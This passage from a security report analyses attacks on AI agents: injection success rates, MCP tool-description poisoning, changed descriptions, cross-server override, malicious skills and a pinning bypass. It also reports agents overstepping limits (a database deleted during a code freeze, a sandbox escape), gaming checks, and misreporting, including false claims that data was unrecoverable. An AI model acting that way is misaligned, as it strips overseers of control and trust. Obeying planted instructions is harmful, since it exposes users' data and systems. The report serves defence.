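EchoLeak relied on a combination that Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops the theft, but the ways out are easy to overlook. Copilot leaked data without needing a messaging tool, because the software around it loaded images. A reviewer who looked only at a list of Copilot's tools would probably have missed that.

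The coding agent has the whole combination, since it can read the team's chat, reads bug reports from strangers, and can post replies on a public tracker. But the rule is about data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to delete a database or release an altered product doesn't need private data or a way to send it out, only untrusted content that the agent reads and an agent with enough authority.

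### How often injection works

The most detailed figures come from a public contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 people competed for a total of $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools for shopping or healthcare, worked in code repositories or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the attacker wrote one piece of outside content, such as the body of an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. One such action was marking an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong.

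Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, because contestants saw the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually have to find out both. But the contest did not count attacks that worked but left traces in the reply, and contestants could not adjust an attack mid-conversation.

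The models in that contest date from 2025, and the published figures for newer ones are less detailed. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. In a November 2026 contest, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded break rates per attempt from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model, so that range does not measure injection alone. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which is built on long business tasks, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that the choice of task can determine whether a model appears safe.

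Attackers can try repeatedly, so a low success rate per attempt can still give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 100 attempts, that is about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
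| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal. If an attack always works on one agent in a hundred and never on the others, its average success rate is 1%, but someone who repeats it 100 times against the same agent still has only a 1% chance. Real attacks fall between this case and full independence. In early experiments by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, repeating attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder to hijack than others. Attackers can also vary their text, which makes the independent figure a better guide. In the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants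 were running out of ideas.

An agent can still be vulnerable even if no attack succeeds in testing. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 trials were independent, a standard statistical rule would put the upper limit on the true success rate at about 0.4%. But the trials repeated the same 72 scenarios, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

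The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a different kind of attack, which worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs. Rehberger built a website that looked like an archive of notebooks and asked the agent to summarize a page. The site blocked the agent's normal request, so the agent tried again with a command-line tool and received a compressed folder. It unpacked the folder, declined to run the unfamiliar program inside, and wrote a small script instead. But it ran the script inside the folder, where Rehberger had placed a file with the same name as a standard software component, so the script loaded Rehberger's file instead of the real one.

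Rehberger arranged the agent's surroundings so that a series of sensible steps ended in running an attacker's code. Nothing on the site told the agent to do anything harmful, so a filter that searches for hidden instructions would have found nothing. The attack is closer to what happened to Hardy's compiler than to the attacks of Greshake and colleagues.

### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, which was false. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate the databases its agents use for development from the live ones.

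No attacker was involved in the deletion, but the freeze existed only as text in the agent's context. The model could fail to obey that text, just as it can fail to ignore a stranger's instruction in a prompt injection. In Replit's case, no other software restricted the agent's access to the database.

In a well-documented case from 2026, the damage extended to outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the company found a fourth incident in August. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration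 mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic had started looking because of an incident at OpenAI. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, somebody had left internet access open by mistake.

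Such events are rare, but researchers also measure milder versions on ordinary work. Gray Swan's tracker records how often agents cheat, which means satisfying a check or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the two Gemini models suggests that a developer's newer models can behave much better than its older ones. A company's tasks probably offer fewer chances to cheat than the test does, but if they offered as many, agents that cheat at the 0.8% rate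 and complete 1,000 tasks a day would cheat eight times a day. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects thousands of complaints that users have posted about agents, but doesn't verify them.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and still 34% among those that had seen an AI reviewer reject one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A teammate's cheat reaches an agent much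 as an injection does, as text in its context, although nobody wrote it to mislead.

### Security incident, accident or insider's act

When an agent does damage that nobody wanted, the choice of label affects who investigates and what they look for.

Harm that an agent causes without an attacker is still a security incident for the organization affected. Hugging Face's staff could not have known at first whether a person was directing the intrusion, and they would have had to cut off access and preserve the logs in either case. NIST's broad definition of an incident fits such events well. But security work tends to look for an attacker, so its classifications can omit events that have none. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors from their review, so a team using only their eight classes of attack could not classify the Replit deletion.

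People who call the event an accident look for the conditions that allowed it, such as a misconfigured test or a development agent with access to live data, and change them. Replit did this when it separated its databases, a change that would limit a hijacked agent just as well. The weakness of this approach is that it often assumes parts fail independently and don't respond to the barriers around them. Vaid's results count against the first assumption, and the second did not hold for OpenAI's models, which found and used a flaw in the barrier itself.

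An insider is someone with legitimate access who goes beyond what the organization allows. Companies guard against insiders by giving each person narrow permissions, requiring two people for dangerous actions, and keeping logs that the person can't edit. They also don't rely on the suspect's own account, a precaution that suits agents well. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored.

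The comparison with employees has limits. The threat of dismissal or prosecution does not deter a model, and a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, which share its weaknesses more closely than thousands of employees would share theirs. The comparison also suggests a motive, which the evidence from these cases does not establish. But the controls work without any assumption about motive, so they are useful for deciding what an agent may do. The accident approach is more useful afterwards, for finding out what went wrong.

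Anthropic's response drew on more than one of these views. The configuration mistake makes its four cases look like accidents, and such a mistake alone would not change an assessment of the model. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and cited the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests as a reason for its greater uncertainty.

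### Agents that attackers use as tools

Some attackers run agents of their own. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organizations, with the agent doing most of the work. The group had falsely told the model that the intrusions were legitimate security testing.

A hijacked agent uses its owner's authority for somebody else's purposes. An agent run by an attacker starts with no authority over the target and has to obtain it as a human intruder would, by stealing passwords or exploiting flaws. News reports often group both as "AI attacks". The older schemes handle attackers' agents fairly well. Howard and Longstaff's entry for an "autonomous agent" among attackers' tools can be stretched to cover a language model that breaks into computers on its user's orders. The target may not use AI at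 all, in which case reviewing its own agents and their permissions would not protect it.

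## How tool-connecting protocols are attacked

The company's coding agent connects to four MCP servers. Whoever runs each server writes its tool descriptions, which normally enter the model's context as soon as the agent connects, whereas a hostile bug report can affect the agent only after the agent reads it.

### How MCP works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three roles. The *host* is the application that runs the model, here the coding agent's harness. For each *server*, the host creates one *client*, which communicates only with that server. *Architecture* (2026), part of the MCP specification, sets out the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation and combines the material from all the servers.

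The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), another part, defines how a tool call works:

1. The client asks the server for its tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The specification's example is a weather tool that takes a city name or zip code.
2. The host puts the descriptions into the model's context, next to those from the other servers.
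3. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs, and the client sends them to the server.
4. The server does the work and returns a result, such as text or an image. The host adds the result to the context.

The list of tools can change at any time. A server can notify clients of a change, and they fetch the list again. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

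Credentials stay outside the model's context. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a local server, which runs on the user's own machine, reads passwords and keys from its startup settings. A remote server that requires authorization receives an access token with every request. Each server must reject tokens meant for other servers, so a hostile server can't reuse the token it receives at an honest one.

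These rules don't solve Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the client attaches the same valid token to a call whether the user or a stranger's text prompted it.

### Who runs MCP, and what changed in 2026

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation set up by Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. According to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. In November 2026 the project moved to two releases a year, with the next due on March 30, 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

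The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had only one release in 2026, on July 28. By then developers were downloading the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's release post (2026). The release's security changes mostly concern authorization. One defends against mix-up attacks, in which a client that uses several token-issuing services sends a one-time code from an honest service to an attacker's service. If a response identifies the service that issued it, the client must now check that identity before using the code. Clients also must not reuse one service's credentials with another.

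The Agentic AI Foundation says the check closes an entire class of mix-up attacks, which matter more for MCP because one client usually connects to many servers. I think this claim is too strong, because the specification only recommends that services identify themselves, and a client may continue if a service doesn't identify itself and hasn't advertised that it will.

The release also removed sessions, which let a server remember earlier requests on the same connection. A server that needs to keep track of something like a shopping cart now issues a reference that the model passes back in later calls. Unless the server checks who is asking, someone who guesses another user's reference could get into that user's cart, according to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance.

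None of the changes in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) limits what a tool description may contain or ties a user's approval to a particular wording of that description. The release made it harder to steal or misuse tokens, but it did little to stop text from misleading the model.

### Four attacks through text

In *tool-description poisoning*, a server's operator puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) demonstrated this against Cursor, a coding agent, using a tool that supposedly just added two numbers. The description contained instructions to first read two sensitive files, including a private key for logging in to other machines, and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. Cursor complied after asking the user to approve the call, but its approval dialog showed a simplified version that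 left out the key.

Invariant Labs calls this a specialized form of indirect prompt injection. Because the model is supposed to be guided by tool descriptions, it has more reason to comply with instructions in them than with instructions injected into a bug report. A description can also mislead without containing any instruction. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who word a description to match common requests as closely as possible, so that the model chooses their tool over a legitimate one.

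In a *changed description* attack, the tool is harmless when the user approves it and hostile later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it to packages that turn malicious after developers have come to trust them. The attack is easiest with remote servers. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that their operators can change a description whenever they like, or on a timer, without the victim doing anything. A local server changes only when the user installs an update, which gives the user a chance to review the changes, though Schneider thinks few people do.

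In *cross-server override*, the description of one server's tool changes how the agent uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a hostile one that offered the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained the false claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

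The agent never had to call the hostile tool, so a log of tool calls would show only the trusted email tool. MCP's separation between servers also held. The hostile server had no access to the email server, and information from the two was combined only in the model's context. At the company, the operator of the chat server could use the same method to change how the agent uses its deployment tool, and the cloud host would receive a normal request with a valid credential.

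Attackers can also exploit tool names. The specification warns that two servers may both have a tool called "search", and that server names aren't guaranteed to be unique either. It recommends that clients add a prefix to tell such tools apart.

In the fourth attack, *hostile content from an honest server*, an outsider puts instructions in material that a legitimate tool later returns.

The best-known example is a May 2025 demonstration against the official MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting site. The researchers who had attacked Cursor posted an issue containing instructions in a public repository. Playing the repository's owner, they then asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue through GitHub's server, used the same access token to read the owner's private repositories, and copied what it found into a proposed change to the public repository, where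 anyone could read it. The leaked material included the owner's salary and plans to move abroad, but no real user lost data.

GitHub's server worked correctly throughout. It returned an issue and some private files and posted a proposed change, all of which the token allowed. An auditor who read all of the server's code and tool descriptions would have found nothing wrong. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak.

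An attack can combine tools from different servers. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project discusses a demonstration in which a calendar event carried hostile instructions, an MCP calendar server delivered them, and a separate tool could run code on the user's machine. The project argues that the code-running tool would be just as dangerous if it were built into the host, but that MCP makes such combinations easy to assemble. The risk therefore depends on everything connected in a session, and a company that approves servers one at a time can miss it.

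| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Where the model reads it | When a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-description poisoning | The server's operator | The tool's description | Before approving the server |
| Changed description | The operator, or someone who has taken over the server | A later version of the description | Only after the change |
| Cross-server override | The operator of one server | A description that affects another server's tool | Before approval, if the reviewer considers the other servers |
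| Hostile content from an honest server | Anyone who can post where the tool reads | The tool's result | Only while the agent is running |

The first three categories can overlap. A changed description is defined by when the text arrives, and an override by which tool it affects. An operator could therefore get a harmless tool for adding numbers approved, then rewrite its description a month later to redirect email the company sends through a separate tool. An investigator should record every category that applies, because each calls for a different fix. For example, comparing descriptions with their approved versions would catch the change, but not an override that was there from the start.

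The line between these three and hostile content is clearer because it depends on whether the attacker controls the server. Truong-Le and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their class for tool and MCP attacks covers cases where manipulating the tool's interface is decisive, which would put the GitHub case under prompt injection instead. That class is the largest in their review of 284 attacks, but its size reflects how many distinct attacks people have documented and is weak evidence of how often attackers use them.

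Protocols that connect agents to each other have similar weaknesses. In Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025, an agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills, and other agents use the card to decide what to delegate to it. A malicious card can work like a malicious tool description, and a malicious reply can work like a malicious tool result. Unlike a simple tool such as a weather lookup, a malicious agent can also reason about what it receives and try again.

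### How often poisoned descriptions work

Wang and colleagues measured this in *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They wrote 1,312 malicious test cases covering ten kinds of harm, each with a poisoned description designed to make the agent misuse a legitimate tool, and tried them on 20 models. The attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. More capable models were often easier to attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to these models following instructions better.

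Attackers can also automate the wording of poisoned tool descriptions. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper that reports success rates of up to 84.2% across 12 agents.

These rates are far higher than the 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt in the public contest on indirect prompt injection. Models may well trust tool descriptions much more than other content, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because most of the contest's models were newer and its attackers often had to hide the attack from the user as well. The models in *MCPTox* are now well over a year old, so its figures are better evidence that the attack works than of how current agents would respond to it.

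Evidence from companies that run agents at scale is scarcer. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that Uber has used for more than ten months to watch agents on over 7,200 machines. Ordinary security software can detect that an agent wrote a file, but not which prompt or tool led to it, so Uber's system also records prompts, the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Most of the damage documented in production came from carelessness, including hundreds of credentials that had left the company by accident. The attacks that Li and colleagues report come from exercises and from their own benchmark, in which the system caught 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. Since it missed a third of the benchmark attacks, it could easily have missed real ones at Uber too.

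### Ordinary flaws in MCP software

MCP servers and clients also have the same kinds of bugs as other programs. Microsoft counts 99 vulnerabilities published in 2025 for MCP-related software, each with a CVE, a public identifier for a flaw in a particular product. A hostile tool description is not a flaw in a product, so it normally gets no CVE, although a client that hides the description from its user might get one. The count therefore reflects ordinary bugs more than the four attacks above.

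One of the 99 flaws can be exploited without a language model. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* describes CVE-2025-6514, a bug in mcp-remote, a program that connects local clients to remote servers. When a client needs authorization, the server supplies the address of a login page. Versions of mcp-remote up to 0.1.15 passed this address to the operating system's command line without checking it, so a hostile server could supply an address that ran as a command. This is command injection, which programmers have known how to prevent for decades. The attack would work just as well if a person clicked a button to connect.

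The protocol's security guidance describes several more flaws of this kind, including server-side request forgery, in which a hostile server gives the client addresses inside the company's network and the client fetches them. Some of these addresses belong to cloud services that return credentials to any program that requests them from inside the network.

The guidance also describes a confused deputy that involves no model. Some MCP servers pass requests on to another company's service and use a single identity there for all their users:

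1. A user logs in through the MCP server and consents once. The other company stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember this.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, gives the attacker's own address as the place to send login codes, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The other company recognizes the cookie and the familiar identity, and skips the consent screen.
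4. The login code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the user's account.

The server can prevent this by asking for consent separately for each client. A filter for hostile instructions would not help, because the attack contains none.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers with a general bug-finding tool and a scanner made for MCP. It found conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers (about 137) and signs of tool-description poisoning in 5.5% (about 104).

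Both numbers are uncertain. Automated tools raise false alarms, and a scanner that looks for suspicious wording can flag a clumsy but harmless description. It would also miss a description that is made malicious after the scan, and the survey did not cover servers whose code is private. A share of servers also does not measure how many people use them. Li and colleagues note that one public directory alone listed more than 16,800 servers in 2025, and many of these probably have hardly any users.

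The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises organizations to keep using traditional measures such as authentication and input validation, but warns that established defences do not adequately address the risks from agents. Input validation would have stopped the attack on mcp-remote, but not the problem in the GitHub case, where every input was valid.

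### The dispute over starting servers by command

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command, which it usually takes from a configuration file. Anyone who can change that file can therefore run any command on the machine with the host's permissions.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that many applications accepted server settings from untrusted sources and ran whatever command the settings contained. MCPowered lists Letta AI, LangFlow and Windsurf among the affected products and reports a total of more than 150 million downloads. That total counts every reinstallation and automated build, so the number of machines at risk was much smaller.

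OX Security regarded this as a flaw in MCP's design and wanted Anthropic to fix it in the official software kits, which would have protected every application built on them. Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was expected and that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to the kits.

Anthropic is right that a feature for starting programs has to start programs, and that the applications made the mistake by accepting commands from strangers. But when many development teams independently make the same mistake with a shared component, changing the component is usually easier and more reliable than correcting each team. The kits could, for instance, refuse by default to start any program the developer has not listed. This would inconvenience some users and not stop an attacker who can misuse a listed program, but it would block the simplest attacks.

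The protocol's guidance requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the user the full, exact command and get explicit approval before running it. It also recommends running servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. The sandbox seems the better protection, since many users will approve a long command they don't understand.

An approval screen may also never appear if the agent can edit the configuration file. Instructions in a bug report could lead the agent to add a new "server" to the file, and the host would run the attacker's command the next time it started. The company should therefore block the coding agent's access to that file, even if it trusts all four of its servers.

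## Malicious skills, plugins and instruction files

Blocking the coding agent's access to its configuration file does not protect against malicious instructions in files that the company installed on purpose. Strangers wrote nine of the agent's twelve skills, and the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in them.

*Agentic supply-chain compromise* is harm that comes through a third-party component, meaning anything that equips the agent for its work, such as a skill, an MCP server, an instruction file or the agent's own software. A plugin is a bundle that can contain several of these. A bug report is material the agent works on, so hostile instructions in one count only as indirect prompt injection. The distinction is useful because a company can choose who supplies its components and drop a bad supplier, but it can't choose who files bug reports.

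Under the definition, a skill whose script steals a password is a compromise even if nobody fools the model, and so is a skill whose text leads the agent to send the password away.

### Dependencies that arrive after release

The developer of an ordinary program names its libraries before release, so a reviewer can list every dependency, record its exact version and inspect it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, contrast this with an agent booking a flight to Berlin and a hotel near a conference. The agent searches the web, finds a blog post about a hotel discount, and downloads and runs a software library that the post recommends. Nobody could have inspected either before the agent's release, because nobody knew the agent would use them.

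Jiang and colleagues divide such runtime dependencies into two supply chains. The *data supply chain* carries what the agent reads, either for one session or, through its memory and knowledge bases, for many. In one attack they review, poisoning 0.1% of a collection of documents was enough to succeed on 70% of the targeted questions. The *tool supply chain* determines what the agent can do, and it has three phases:

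- In discovery, the model picks a tool for the task. Attackers can register a package name that models tend to invent, or word a description so that the model prefers their tool.
- In implementation, software fetches and loads the tool's code. Attackers can hide a backdoor in that code or in one of its dependencies.
- In invocation, the tool runs with particular inputs and credentials. Attackers can steer a genuine tool towards a harmful use.

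A skill belongs to both chains, since its text enters the context like data and gives the agent new abilities like a tool.

Jiang and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast with ordinary software in places. They give "verified vendor" as the source of traditional dependencies, but anyone can publish on npm, and many ordinary programs download updates while they run. Their stronger point is that an agent's model selects dependencies itself, often from text that a stranger wrote. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (August 2026) gives a real example. Researchers looked at llms.txt files, which websites provide as guides for AI models, and found references on 120 domains that nobody had claimed. An attacker who claims one can decide what an agent receives when it follows the reference.

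### How a skill reaches an agent, and who agrees to what

A downloaded skill usually goes through four stages:

1. *Creation.* An author writes instructions and sometimes scripts. Aguirre, in *AI Agent Skills*, gives examples such as sending email or updating a Trello board.
2. *Distribution.* The author lists the skill in a marketplace. The two main ones are ClawHub and skills.sh. Many listings only point to a repository that the author controls, so the author can change the files without changing the listing.
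3. *Installation.* A user runs a command that copies the files to the agent's machine.
4. *Execution.* The agent sees a short description of each installed skill. When a task seems to match one, it loads the full text and follows it, running any scripts that the text calls for.

Users consent to a plugin when they install it, but mostly on the basis of its name and description. Kapner (2026) writes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that a Claude Code plugin gets full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. Kapner also writes that most developers install plugins without reading any of the code, and that the marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or sandbox.

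The harness may prompt the user for consent again before it runs a command. The user then sees the command but not the sentence in the skill that led to it. Usually the user gets no prompt when the agent loads a skill, when the author publishes a new version, or when the skill's text sends the agent to another page. A developer at the company might install a skill for formatting release notes and never learn that its text is in the same context as work involving the deployment credential.

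One approval can also cover several kinds of component. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and the maker of the Cursor code editor published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for plugins that combine skills with settings for MCP servers. Researchers had posted tests of 2,826 malicious skill files a day earlier, as Vaughan (2026) notes in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*. The attacks worked about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% on Qwen Code. These rates, like those for poisoned tool descriptions, are far higher than the rates in the public contest on indirect injection.

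### Malware in a skill's script

The simplest malicious skills deliver the same kind of malware that criminals have long attached to emails. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, quickly became popular in early 2026. On February 2, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills found within a few days. They posed as helpful automation and delivered programs that steal stored passwords, install further malware or give an attacker remote control.

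Google owns the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and sells threat intelligence based on it. OpenClaw later partnered with VirusTotal to check the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. ThreatDown, another security vendor, adds in *Weaponizing autonomy* that some of ClawHub's most downloaded skills were malware.

Two other vendors have published broader counts. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by the developer-security company Snyk, reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or about one for every 52. Some of the malicious skills were still available when Snyk published. The antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000 (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals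 Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*).

ESET classed about 0.3% of skills as malicious, roughly a sixth of Snyk's share. The two firms examined different collections and used different standards, so neither figure is a good estimate of the chance that a given download is malicious. All of these firms also sell protection against the threats they count. The rise in ESET's numbers is somewhat better evidence that the problem is growing, though more skills or better detection may explain part of it.

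A skill's abilities are weak evidence of whether it is malicious. In ESET's analysis, 23% of skills execute commands for the user, 18% modify files and 33% communicate over the internet without any checks. Most of these are safe in their current versions. Snyk found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills it examined, far more than it confirmed as malicious.

### Instructions in a skill's text

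A skill can be malicious without containing malware. In February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described five techniques in OpenClaw skills, including some that change the agent's behavior in later sessions. A skill can do this by getting the agent to write instructions into its own memory file. ThreatDown warns that these instructions may remain after the user deletes the skill, so cleaning up an infected agent also requires checking its memory file.

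Malicious instructions in a skill have to get past anyone who reads it before installing it. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) addresses this problem. It was published in October and follows VirusTotal's analysis of 35,878 skills from earlier that month. Instructions can be hidden because a person usually reads a formatted page, while the model reads the underlying file, which can contain comments or characters that the page does not display. A careful reviewer who reads the skill on its marketplace page may therefore approve different text from what the agent receives.

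Hostile text can also look like ordinary advice. Prompt Security, which sells protection for AI tools, demonstrated a plugin presented as a way to keep a project's Python libraries secure. When a developer asked Claude to add httpx, a common library for web requests, Claude used the plugin's skill, which fetched an altered copy from the attacker's source that seemed to work. The skill also changed the project's list of dependencies so that later installations would fetch the same copy. A search of the skill for stolen data or known malware would have missed the attack because the harmful code was in the library.

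### Links that change after review

A skill can also contain nothing harmful but direct the agent to a web page for its instructions. The skill's author keeps the page harmless until scanners approve it, then adds malicious instructions. This resembles the attack in which MCP tool descriptions are changed, except that the installed file never changes.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test that the security company AIR ran on the public. AIR put a skill that linked to an outside page in a popular marketplace, advertised it on Instagram and changed the page after the skill was scanned. All the scanners AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The payload collected only the user's email address.

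The scanners' verdicts were correct for the files they examined, so the test is good evidence that a single scan can't establish whether a linked skill is safe. The figure of 26,000 is less certain because it comes from AIR, which sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons. In a later post, AIR said the test had "seized control" of the agents. AIR's page didn't do this, though a hostile page might have.

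Some scanners treat a link as a risk in itself. In a March 2026 audit on the marketplace page for one skill, skills.sh's *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026), Snyk warned of a "runtime URL that controls agent" and rated the problem medium. ESET found that under 1% of the skills it analysed actively seek new instructions from unverified online sources. That is rare enough for a marketplace to ban the practice or examine each case by hand, although 0.5% of a collection of 900,000 would be 4,500 skills.

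An attacker can also take over the repository behind an honest author's skill. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use on 134,000 agents were hijacked this way. AIR says its researchers "showed" this, so the number is better evidence of how many skills were exposed than of how many skills criminals took over.

### A pinned version that could still change

Pinning is one way to deal with components that change after review. A marketplace reviews a plugin once and records the commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

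In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a way around pinning in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned snapshot but did not check which one they received. In Git, the software that manages most code repositories, a branch is a named line of development whose contents can change. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could give a branch the same name as the pinned hash and make it the default. When Claude Code, Codex or Copilot requested the hash, Git supplied the branch, and the agent reported a correct installation. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that used a different branch name. Neither version required the victim to click on anything.

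The fix only requires the agent to compare what it received with the pin and stop if they differ (Constantin, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). AIR reported the flaw to the four companies in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code that month, and AIR confirmed OpenAI's fix in August. Digital Matters (*Plugin4Shell*, 2026) found no fix for Copilot in late September. Google does not plan to patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring for most users. Digital Matters also noticed that the release notes for Anthropic's fixed version did not mention the flaw, so a company that uses such notes to decide which updates are urgent could have delayed this one.

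GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so plugins hosted there were exposed only to the Gemini CLI variant of the attack. AIR mentions this significant limit, though its headline refers to millions of affected agents. Hostile components had already reached users in 2025, so AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is true only if "vulnerability" excludes such components.

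### Altered servers and extensions

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service, though Postmark did not publish it. In September 2025 the security company Koi, which sells tools for controlling such add-ons, reported that the first fifteen versions had worked as promised, but the sixteenth added a line of code that sent the package's author a hidden copy of every email. A developer who reviewed an earlier version when installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

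The most serious recent case involved the software of an agent itself. On October 29, 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the extension marketplace of the Cursor editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 13, traces how the attacker got there:

1. Fireworks, an AI company that worked for Cursor, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it.
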